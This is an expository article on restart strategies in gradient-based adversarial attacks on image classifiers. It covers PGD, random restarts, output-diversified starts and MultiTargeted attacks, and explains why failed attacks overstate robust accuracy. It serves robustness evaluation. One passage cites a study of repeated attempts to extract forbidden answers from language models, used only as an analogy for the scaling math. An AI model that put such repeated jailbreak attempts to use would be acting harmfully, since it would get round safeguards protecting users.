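# Restart strategies in adversarial attacks on neural networks, and their effect on gradient-based defences

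## What is a gradient-based attack, and what is a restart?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a faint pattern was added. An adversarial attack is a method for finding such inputs. Criminals might use one against a malware filter, but researchers mostly use attacks to test proposed defences. They measure a network's robustness by the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack.

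Most of these attacks follow a gradient. The attacker computes which small change to each pixel would raise the network's error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. This search can get stuck at an image that the network still classifies correctly, even though a misclassified one lies nearby. Attackers therefore usually run the attack again on the same image with something changed. Each new run is called a restart, and the result that counts is the worst one for the network across all runs. The measured robustness therefore depends partly on the restarts.

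### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of C classes. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1$ to $z_C$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves order. If y is the true label, the classifier is right when $z_y$ is the largest logit.

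Attackers in this literature are usually white-box, meaning they know the network's architecture and every weight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. A white-box attacker can differentiate the network's output with respect to the input pixels. This uses the same backpropagation algorithm as training, but the attacker changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observe that robustness against untargeted attacks is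 harder for a defender to claim, because those attacks are easier.

The attacker's changes to the image must be limited, or the attack is trivial. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses this limit as a set of allowed perturbations, called the perturbation set. The usual choice is an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. The paper uses ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small grey handwritten digits, and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The allowed images then form a box around x with one dimension per pixel value, cut off where a value would fall below 0 or rise above 1. The box should be small enough that a person would still give the altered image its original label. The paper mentions an earlier one that reported 70% accuracy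 at ε = 0.7. That result cannot mean much, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Other bounds limit, for instance, the Euclidean length of the change, but Carlini and Wagner say that none of these bounds measures human perception perfectly.

### A loss to climb

The attacker wants some wrong class to overtake the true one. Stated directly, the objective is a function that equals 0 while the classifier is right and 1 once it is wrong. A gradient search can do nothing with it, because the function is flat on either side of the jump and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out, this discontinuity is the reason for putting a surrogate loss in its place, that is, a function of the logits that rises gradually as the classifier comes closer to a mistake.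 Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two most common ones:

$$\text{cross-entropy loss} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{margin loss} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Some papers use the opposite sign and minimise it. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class. The margin loss is −1 and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.35. If the attacker raises the second logit alone to 4.5, the classifier becomes wrong, with a margin loss of +0.5 and a cross-entropy loss of about 0.99.

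Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, has no such fixed threshold. With ten classes, a value below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer and a value above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. In between, the outcome depends on how the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability. An attacker can therefore raise the cross-entropy considerably while the image is still classified correctly. Gowal and colleagues nevertheless found that the two losses do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some.

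### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derive it by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of $\delta_i g_i$, and under an $\ell_\infty$ bound the attacker does best to move every pixel the full ε in the direction of the sign of its own gradient:

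$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The loss grows by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the $g_i$, so small gradients across many pixels add up to a large increase. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced.

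Networks are not linear, though, and one leap of length ε relies on a slope that the attacker measured only at x. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps and measures the slope afresh at each. (The name is a misnomer here, since the attacker climbs the loss.) Writing ξ for the current image, α for the step size and S for the set of allowed images around x, the update is

$$\xi^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S}\left(\xi^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\right)$$

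where $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient at $\xi^{(k)}$ and Proj returns the nearest allowed image. For the $\ell_\infty$ box the projection is only clipping: any pixel that has left its permitted range goes back to the edge.

A two-pixel image can illustrate one step of PGD. Let the original be (0.50, 0.98) with ε = 0.10. The first pixel may lie between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second between 0.88 and 1.00, since brightness stops at 1. After a few steps, the attack has reached (0.58, 0.95), where the gradient is (0.3, −2.0). The signs are plus and minus, so a step with α = 0.04 leads to (0.62, 0.91). The projection moves the first pixel back to 0.60 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (0.60, 0.91). The second pixel's gradient was almost seven times as large as the first's, but both pixels moved by 0.04 before clipping because the step uses only the signs. If the signs were the same at every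 step, PGD would end at the corner (0.60, 0.88), which FGSM reaches from the original in one step, so the extra steps help only if a gradient changes sign along the way.

The number and size of steps vary between papers. Mądry and colleagues attack their MNIST network with 40 steps of 0.01, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of a quarter of ε. Gowal and colleagues often replace the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent history of gradients, and found it more consistent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

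### The restart loop

Nothing in a PGD step is random. On a network with no randomness of its own, a second run with the same starting point, loss and step sizes would end exactly where the first did, so a restart has to change something. Gowal and colleagues write the whole procedure as a loop, which for one image goes as follows:

1. Choose a surrogate loss for this run.
2. Draw a starting point from the set of allowed images.
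3. Take K projected steps up the gradient of the surrogate loss.
4. After each step, check the current image against the worst one so far, and keep whichever is worse.
5. Stop as soon as the network misclassifies an image. Otherwise go back to the first step, until the allotted number of runs is used up.

This loop uses two different losses. The surrogate loss guides the steps, but the comparison in step 4 uses the quantity the evaluator cares about, which for a classifier is whether the classification is correct. In that case, stopping once an image is misclassified does not weaken the attack, because all misclassifications count equally.

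Most people use "random restarts" to mean repeated runs from different random starting points. Carlini and Wagner recommended several of them in 2016 because gradient descent is greedy and can get stuck in a local minimum (they minimise where others maximise). The common choice of starting point is a uniformly random point in the box. Carlini and Wagner sample from a ball whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example so far, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses half that distance. The starting point can also matter because the steps may be too short to cross the box. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, and the MNIST box is 0.6 wide, so a run that begins at one edge cannot reach the other.

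An attacker can also change the target class. The attacker picks one wrong class $t$ and tries to maximize $z_t - z_y$, rather than using whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues does this with a different $t$ on each restart. Their algorithm treats each new target as a new surrogate loss, so the distinction between changing the target and changing the loss is partly a matter of convention. But an attacker can also change the form of the loss, for example from cross-entropy to margin, without fixing a target class. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence, relies partly on using different forms of loss.

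Evaluators combine the runs image by image, counting the model as correct on an image only if no run fools it. Suppose that of ten images, the first run fools the model on numbers 1 to 4 and the second on numbers 3 to 6. Each run alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, and so does their average, but the combined accuracy is 40% because the model withstands both runs on only four images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports both kinds of figure for a group of image models. It gives the average success rate over several runs, then repeats the attack with three random starts per image, which raised the success rates on every dataset but did not change the models' ranking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* also takes the worst of three restarts for each image.

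A restart can help only on images where the first run failed. In SecML-Torch's software tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, a single PGD run lowers a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on twenty test images from 95% to zero, so more runs cannot lower it further. Where the first run fails, each restart requires another K forward and backward passes through the network.

### What a failed attack leaves open

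A network is robust at an image x if no allowed image around x fools it. One successful attack proves that the network is not robust at x, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because the attacker has tried only a few hundred or a few thousand points in a box that has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since the attacker has to show only one allowed image that fools the network, while the defender has to show that there are none.

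Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. Every adversarial example that the attacker misses counts in the network's favour, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps, so the same network's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 45.8%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate and becomes more precise as the test set grows. Adding test images does not remove the upward bias that missed adversarial examples cause in robust accuracy.

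The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that covers the whole perturbation set, an approach that Carlini and Wagner consider sound but substantially harder in practice. Without a proof, the strength of a failed attack as evidence depends on whether it would have found adversarial examples if the network had them, which is the question Uesato and colleagues raise about any evaluation.

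Gradient masking is one reason why the answer may be no. The term covers any property of a model that makes its gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples that exist. A simple case is a network that first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move the input, although a somewhat larger change inside the box may well flip the label. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists other forms, such as gradients that are very small, noisy or wrongly pointed, and adds that a defender may produce them unintentionally. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) points out that an attacker can get around such a defence by finding the sensitive directions another way, for example from a substitute model, after which the old attack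 works again. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

Adversarial training tries to remove adversarial examples by generating them during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM images, and the error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach on each image within the perturbation set, averaged over the training data. They approximate the inner maximum with PGD from a random start. They do not restart within a training step, since each image gets a new starting point the next time it is used. Athalye and colleagues attacked the resulting networks without invalidating Mądry and colleagues' claims, and concluded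 that this kind of training does not obfuscate gradients. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes adversarial training as the dominant framework among defences.

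## How much does restarting from another point find?

A random restart changes only the starting point. Some starting points lead PGD to a misclassified image and the others do not, so each image has a number p, the share of the box from which PGD succeeds. A run from a uniformly random start succeeds with probability p, and the value of further runs depends on how large p is. (It also depends on the attack, since a longer run may succeed from a start where a shorter one gives out.)

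### The chance of success after N runs

One run fails with probability 1 − p. The attacker draws the starting points independently, so the probability that N runs all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The attack as a whole succeeds unless every run fails:

$$P(\text{success after } N \text{ runs}) = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| p | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
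| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

While N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance that at least one run succeeds is close to N times p, so doubling the runs nearly doubles it. At N = 1/p it is about 63% for any small p, because the chance that every run fails, $(1 - 1/N)^N$, is close to 1/e for large N. To reach 95% the attacker needs about 3/p runs, which is 299 for p = 0.01 and about 30,000 for p = 0.0001.

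An evaluator usually has to estimate p from a series of failures. If 20 restarts on an image all fail, the evaluator still cannot safely rule out that one starting point in eight leads to an adversarial example, because an image with p = 1/8 would survive 20 restarts about 7% of the time. In general, N failures make it unlikely that p is much above 3/N, but they can never distinguish a very small p from p = 0. An image can have p = 0 either because it has no adversarial example in the box or because it has some that PGD reaches from almost no starting point.

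### Averaging over a test set

Robust accuracy is an average over many images, and p can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Suppose that, of 100 test images, 30 have p = 0.5, ten have p = 0.01, ten have p = 0.0001 and the other 50 have no adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. The expected accuracy is 84.9% after one run, 69.1% after ten, 63.6% after 100 and 53.7% after 10,000. Between the 500th and the 1,000th run it falls only from 59.6% to 59.0%. Someone who plotted only those runs could easily conclude that accuracy had levelled off at 59%, which is nine points too high.

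The curve flattens because the first few runs remove the images that are easy to attack, and another run is unlikely to succeed on most of those that remain.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out this effect in general, for language models that make repeated attempts at a mathematics problem and for attackers who make repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer out of a model. If f(p) is the density of p over the test set, the average share of items still unsolved after N attempts is

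$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\, dp$$

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/(N + 1), so the attack has still not succeeded on 9.1% of the images after ten runs and 1.0% after 100. If every image had p = 0.5, which is the same average, only 0.1% would remain after ten runs. With the even spread, the next run on an image succeeds with probability 1/(N + 2) after N failures, so the chance of success falls with each failure.

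The decline is slower still if more of the images have a p close to zero. For a Beta distribution, a standard family of densities on the interval from 0 to 1, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ once N is large, where α is the parameter that controls how thickly the density piles up near zero. Halving the number of survivors then takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many runs. That is twice as many for α = 1, four times for α = 0.5 and 1,024 times for α = 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears for large N exactly when the density near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. The hardest items alone therefore settle the long-run rate. (They state their results for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the surviving share when few items survive.)

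Their data fit this account. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula for a single p requires, while the average over problems followed a power law. The exception was a version of Llama 3 on which the attack succeeded for every prompt within the budget. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The same mathematics applies to restarts, except that many test images for a fairly robust network have p exactly 0, which a smooth density doesn't allow for. The curve therefore levels off above zero, and an extrapolated power law would overstate what restarts can find. Gowal and colleagues saw the gains from random restarts level off on CIFAR-10 and suspected that some images had a low chance of a good start.

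On MNIST, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked their own adversarially trained MNIST network. Its accuracy on 1,000 images was 92.7% after one run of 200 steps and 88.0% after 10,000 runs. The comparison is rough because the networks and step sizes differ, but 19 extra restarts lowered accuracy by more than half as many points as 9,999 did. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD against another network from Mądry's group and measured 89.03% accuracy with 50 runs of 100 steps, and 88.21% with 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps, which is 360 times as many steps in total.

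A few restarts may make little difference when comparing models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders with ten-step PGD, once with one restart and once with five. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders, was above 0.97. However, the extra runs used the same kind of attack as the first, so any images that this kind of attack misses would still count in a model's favour.

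### A hundred thousand restarts on a few images

Mądry and colleagues looked at the individual runs behind such averages. Using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, they took five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box around each one. They let every run continue until the cross-entropy loss stopped rising. On both kinds of network, the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, but they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

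The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the directions from the original image to different end points were close to perpendicular. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the box contains many separate local maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that, in training, the loss as a function of the weights has many local minima of similar depth.

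They reasoned that if PGD keeps arriving at the same loss, other attacks that use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will probably not find much better maxima, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and compared the idea to cryptography, where a scheme need only resist attackers with limited computing power. They offered this as a conjecture and acknowledged that their runs might have missed some isolated maxima with a much larger loss.

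The evidence for the conjecture is limited to the images tested and to uniform starts on the cross-entropy loss. Within those limits, 100,000 runs without an outlier make it unlikely, by the 3/N rule, that more than about three starting points in 100,000 lead to one. Runs with similar losses can still differ in classification. If the losses cluster near the point where the label flips, a small difference decides the outcome, which would explain how 20 restarts could still lower the MNIST accuracy by 2.5 points or more. The pattern also depends on the training method. On a network trained with logit pairing, a penalty on the logits, Mosbach and colleagues found images whose loss became high only from a few starts.

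Another weakness is that the network responds in very similar ways to uniformly sampled starting points. An evaluator therefore learns less from a hundred thousand searches that start this way than from the same number of more varied searches.

### Different pixels, similar logits

Two random points in the box differ in nearly every pixel, yet the network may assign them almost the same logits. The arithmetic is easiest if one treats the network as linear inside the box, as in the derivation of FGSM, so that a change δ moves a logit with gradient g by the sum of $g_i \delta_i$. If each $\delta_i$ is uniform between −ε and ε, it has mean zero and standard deviation ε/√3. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum has standard deviation

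$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}} \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

An attacker who follows the signs of the gradient moves the same logit by ε times the sum of the $|g_i|$, with no cancellation. If all D gradient entries have the same size, the ratio of the two movements is √(3D), which is 96 for CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072. A typical random start therefore moves the logit about one per cent as far as a gradient-sign change within the same limits. Real gradients are uneven, which makes the ratio smaller, and real networks are not linear inside the box, but the effects of random changes to individual inputs still tend to cancel.

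Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew ten uniform starting points for each of 100 images and computed the distance between the logits of every pair on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The mean distance was 0.38. Two ordinary PGD steps from each start raised it only to 0.43, presumably because these steps all increase the same loss and push the logits in the same direction. For one image, the margin loss at 100 uniform starts clustered around −1.0.

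### Output-diversified initialisation

Their remedy is to choose the variety in the logits and let the gradient find pixels that produce it. They call the method output-diversified initialisation, or ODI. Each restart goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point in the box, and draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each of the C classes. Call the list of weights w.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the weighted sum of the logits, $w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_C z_C$.
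3. Move every pixel by a full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and project back into the box.
4. Repeat the second and third steps once, with the same weights.
5. Run PGD from the resulting point with its usual loss.

With three classes and w = (−0.6, 0.9, 0.2), the two preparatory steps lower the first logit, raise the second strongly and raise the third a little, as far as the box permits. The next restart draws new weights and may move the logits in a different direction. Two steps of size ε can take a pixel from one edge of the box to the other, so the random start does not limit where the preparation can end. On the same network, ODI starts had a mean pairwise logit distance of 6.41, almost 17 times the figure for uniform starts (the paper rounds this to "about 15 times").

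ODI's weights are drawn without regard to the true label. If the true class happens to get a positive weight, the preparation tends to make the network more confident in the right answer, and PGD then starts from a worse position than the original image. Tashiro and colleagues report that the first ODI restart sometimes does worse than the first uniform one, because a random direction may lead to a poor local optimum. Over several restarts, at least one direction usually helps, and the evaluator keeps the result that is worst for the network, so the bad draws only add computing time. ODI is therefore much more useful as a restart strategy than as a way to improve a single run.

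### What the diversity gains

To make the comparison fair, Tashiro and colleagues gave both methods the same number of gradient computations. Ordinary PGD took k steps from a uniform random start, while ODI took two preparatory steps and then k − 2 PGD steps. Both used the margin loss and 20 restarts. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were adversarially trained and came from Mądry's group. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used an adversarially trained network with added layers that remove noise from its internal features.

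| Data set | ε | Steps per run | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

These are averages of three trials, which varied by at most 0.05 points, so the gain of 1.61 points on CIFAR-10 is far outside the noise, while the gain of 0.10 points on MNIST is barely outside it. ODI's settings hardly affected the result on a CIFAR-10 network, where mean accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47% with 2 to 16 preparatory steps of various sizes.

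Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST gained so little because its network is smaller. Larger networks apply more non-linear transformations, which would widen the gap between variety in the pixels and variety in the logits. Non-linearity may be part of the explanation but cannot be all of it, because the cancellation described above occurs even in a perfectly linear network. Gowal and colleagues also found the MNIST network less linear around its test images than the CIFAR-10 networks they examined. The size of the box may also matter. At ε = 0.3, a uniform start can change a pixel by almost a third of the full brightness range. If the network bends sharply within such a large box, ordinary random starts may already lead PGD to different places.

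The method also helps Carlini and Wagner's attack, which instead looks for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that causes a misclassification. When the best of ten restarts was kept for each image, ODI starts reduced the average length from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet, from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.27 to 2.25 on MNIST.

ODI uses only first-order gradients, so its results bear on the conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. On the networks from Mądry's group, ODI found more adversarial examples than uniform restarts did, but the difference was under two points, so the conjecture was close to true for those networks. It was less accurate for others. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six recently published CIFAR-10 defences with one uniform start, 20 uniform starts and 20 ODI starts. The 19 extra uniform starts lowered the accuracies by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and replacing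 the 20 uniform starts with ODI starts lowered them by a further 0.8 to 17 points.

The largest drop, from 56.49% to 39.52%, moved one defence from third place to last, and the top two defences swapped places. A ranking that stays the same when an evaluator adds more uniform restarts may therefore change with a different kind of start.

### The cost of a better start

Tashiro and colleagues also tuned their attack and compared it with the strongest published results for the public CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks. For CIFAR-10, each restart took ten preparatory steps and 140 PGD steps, with a step size that began at the full ε and fell tenfold twice. Accuracy after 20 restarts was 44.00%. They list 44.03% for the MultiTargeted attack, which aims at a different wrong class on each restart, after 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. The accuracies differ by only three of the 10,000 test images, but the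 tuned attack needed 150 × 20 = 3,000 gradient steps per image and the MultiTargeted attack 1,000 × 180 = 180,000. That is a factor of 60, although Tashiro and colleagues give the reduction in computation as a factor of 50.

The 44.03% given for the older attack needs a small correction. In Gowal and colleagues' table, that figure belongs to a variant that alternates between targeting single classes and using the ordinary margin loss, with 200,000 gradient steps. The pure MultiTargeted attack left 44.05% accuracy after 180,000 steps. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion for CIFAR-10. Even the untuned ODI attack, with 20 restarts of 20 steps, did slightly better than tuned PGD from uniform starts with 450 times as many steps (44.45% against 44.51%).

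On MNIST the advantage was much smaller. Tuned ODI left accuracy at 88.13% after 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps, while Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD left it at 88.21% after 1,800 restarts of the same length.

Later attacks have tried to get varied starts with less computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) begins with random weights like those of ODI and records the weights from the runs that produced adversarial examples. It adds these up and uses the signs of the totals to guide two of the C weights in later runs, so earlier successes inform which way it pushes the logits. It draws the other weights at random to keep the starts from becoming too alike.

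*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) instead changes the steps. Its attack, ACG, combines the current gradient with the direction of earlier steps, and so moves around the box more than PGD does. Five random restarts of 100 steps each had almost the same success rate as one deterministic run of 500 steps, so restarting this attack added almost nothing over continuing it. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) says that ACG saves time because it can vary the outputs without restarts. The 2022 comparison does not show such a saving, since both versions took 500 steps.

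ODI spreads its starts in all directions, including useless ones, but an attacker who knows the true label can be more selective. Tashiro and colleagues note that aiming at one wrong class is the same as setting the weights to 1 for the target, −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. They used these weights for the preparatory steps only, then ran ordinary PGD. This did slightly better than random weights on all three data sets, with 44.33% against 44.45% on CIFAR-10, 89.95% against 90.21% on MNIST and 42.2% against 42.3% on ImageNet. Random weights did better for Carlini and Wagner's attack, most clearly on ImageNet, where the average change was 1.32, against 2.30 with targeted starts. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the targeted steps help PGD because, like PGD itself, they raise the score of a wrong class and lower that of the true class.

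## Why does aiming at a different class on each restart find more?

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aims at one wrong class for the whole run, not only for the preparatory steps, and changes that target t from one restart to the next. Each run tries to maximize $z_t - z_y$, the target's logit minus the true class's. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so 180 runs allow 20 per class, each from a new random starting point. The attack as a whole is still untargeted, because any misclassification counts. A run aimed at "cat" also succeeds if the network labels the final image "dog".

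The margin loss differs only in how it picks the wrong class. At each step, it uses whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the current image. This often works, but it can fail when the leading wrong class at the start of a run cannot overtake the true class anywhere in the box. Another class that could overtake the true class may have a lower logit at that point, in which case it contributes nothing to the gradient.

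### One number and three classes

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that consists of a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. Let δ be the attacker's change to the number, anywhere from −1 to 1, and let class 0 be the true class. These logit differences behave as in their example:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

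Class 1 never overtakes class 0, since its difference is at most −0.5, at δ = 1. Class 2's difference reaches +0.5 at δ = −1, so there are adversarial examples near the left end. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts to the right of 0 climbs towards class 1 and stops at δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. A run that starts to the left climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and the probability that at least one of two starts succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

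MultiTargeted makes one run for each wrong class. The run for class 1 goes to the right end and normally fails. The run for class 2 moves left from every starting point, because $z_2 - z_0$ always rises in that direction, so the attack always succeeds within two runs.

In a harder version of the example, two random runs succeed only 25% of the time. This happens, for instance, with

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.6 + 0.4\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -3.6 - 3.7\,\delta$$

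Class 2 can still overtake class 0 at the left end, where its difference is +0.1, but it is the leading wrong class only when δ is below about −0.73, which is 13.4% of the interval. An attacker would need 21 random runs for a 95% chance of success, while two targeted runs are still certain to succeed. So an image can have a very low chance of success per random start even though its adversarial example is easy to reach, because the wrong class that can win is rarely the leading one.

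### Why targeting cannot fail on a linear classifier

The same reasoning works with any number of pixels and classes. Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the pixels throughout the perturbation set. Suppose also that the set is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as the $\ell_\infty$ box does. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted then finds the highest margin loss anywhere in the set, using one run for each of the C − 1 wrong classes. The proof has four steps:

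1. The difference between two linear functions is linear, so $z_t - z_y$ has the same gradient everywhere in the set.
2. Suppose a run has reached some image, and another allowed image has a higher value of $z_t - z_y$. The straight line between them stays inside the set, and the difference rises steadily along it. The run can therefore still climb, and it can come to rest only at the highest value in the whole set.
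3. At any image, the margin loss is the largest of the C − 1 logit differences. Its highest value over the set is therefore the largest of the C − 1 separate maxima, since it makes no difference whether one maximises over images or over classes first.
4. The C − 1 runs have found all of these maxima, so the best of them is the best possible margin.

In this linear setting, the maximum for one class lies at the corner of the box where every pixel has moved by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. A PGD run reaches that corner from any start as long as its steps together can cross the box. A failed attack would prove robustness here, because if none of the maxima is positive, no allowed image can make a wrong class overtake the true one.

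Random restarts on the margin loss have no such guarantee. When the logits are linear, the margin loss is the largest of several linear functions, so it is convex, like the V in the example, and can have local maxima at several corners of the box. The starting point determines which corner a run climbs to. The cross-entropy loss is also convex in this case, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

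The first two steps of the proof require linearity, but the third holds for every classifier. On a real network, the benefit of targeting a different class on each restart therefore depends on whether a gradient search finds the maximum of a single logit difference more reliably than the maximum of the margin loss.

### A million random classifiers

To see how often the choice of class matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers, with weights and biases drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The input was 0, and the attacker could change it by at most 1. They counted only the cases in which some allowed change caused a misclassification. By the theorem, MultiTargeted succeeds in all of these.

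With three classes, two random runs succeeded in 96.16% of cases. They always succeeded when both wrong classes could score higher than the true one, and succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one could. These percentages imply that about half of the cases had only one reachable wrong class. The 100% success rate is easy to explain in one dimension. If the two wrong classes outscore the true one at opposite ends of the interval, a run succeeds at either end. If both outscore it at the same end, the margin loss rises towards that end from every starting point.

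Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with more classes, giving ordinary PGD as many runs as there were wrong classes. PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. This matters for evaluating defences, because a good defence should leave few reachable classes on each image. The percentages probably do not carry over to trained networks, whose weights are nothing like uniform random numbers, but they suggest that random restarts could overstate a good defence's robustness more than a poor one's.

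### Results with equal numbers of steps

Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted on trained networks with the same number of gradient steps. They searched over optimisers, losses and step sizes to tune PGD but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted, so any advantage from tuning went to PGD. The table shows robust accuracy for two networks from Mądry's group and for one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

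| Network | ε | Steps per image | Random restarts | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

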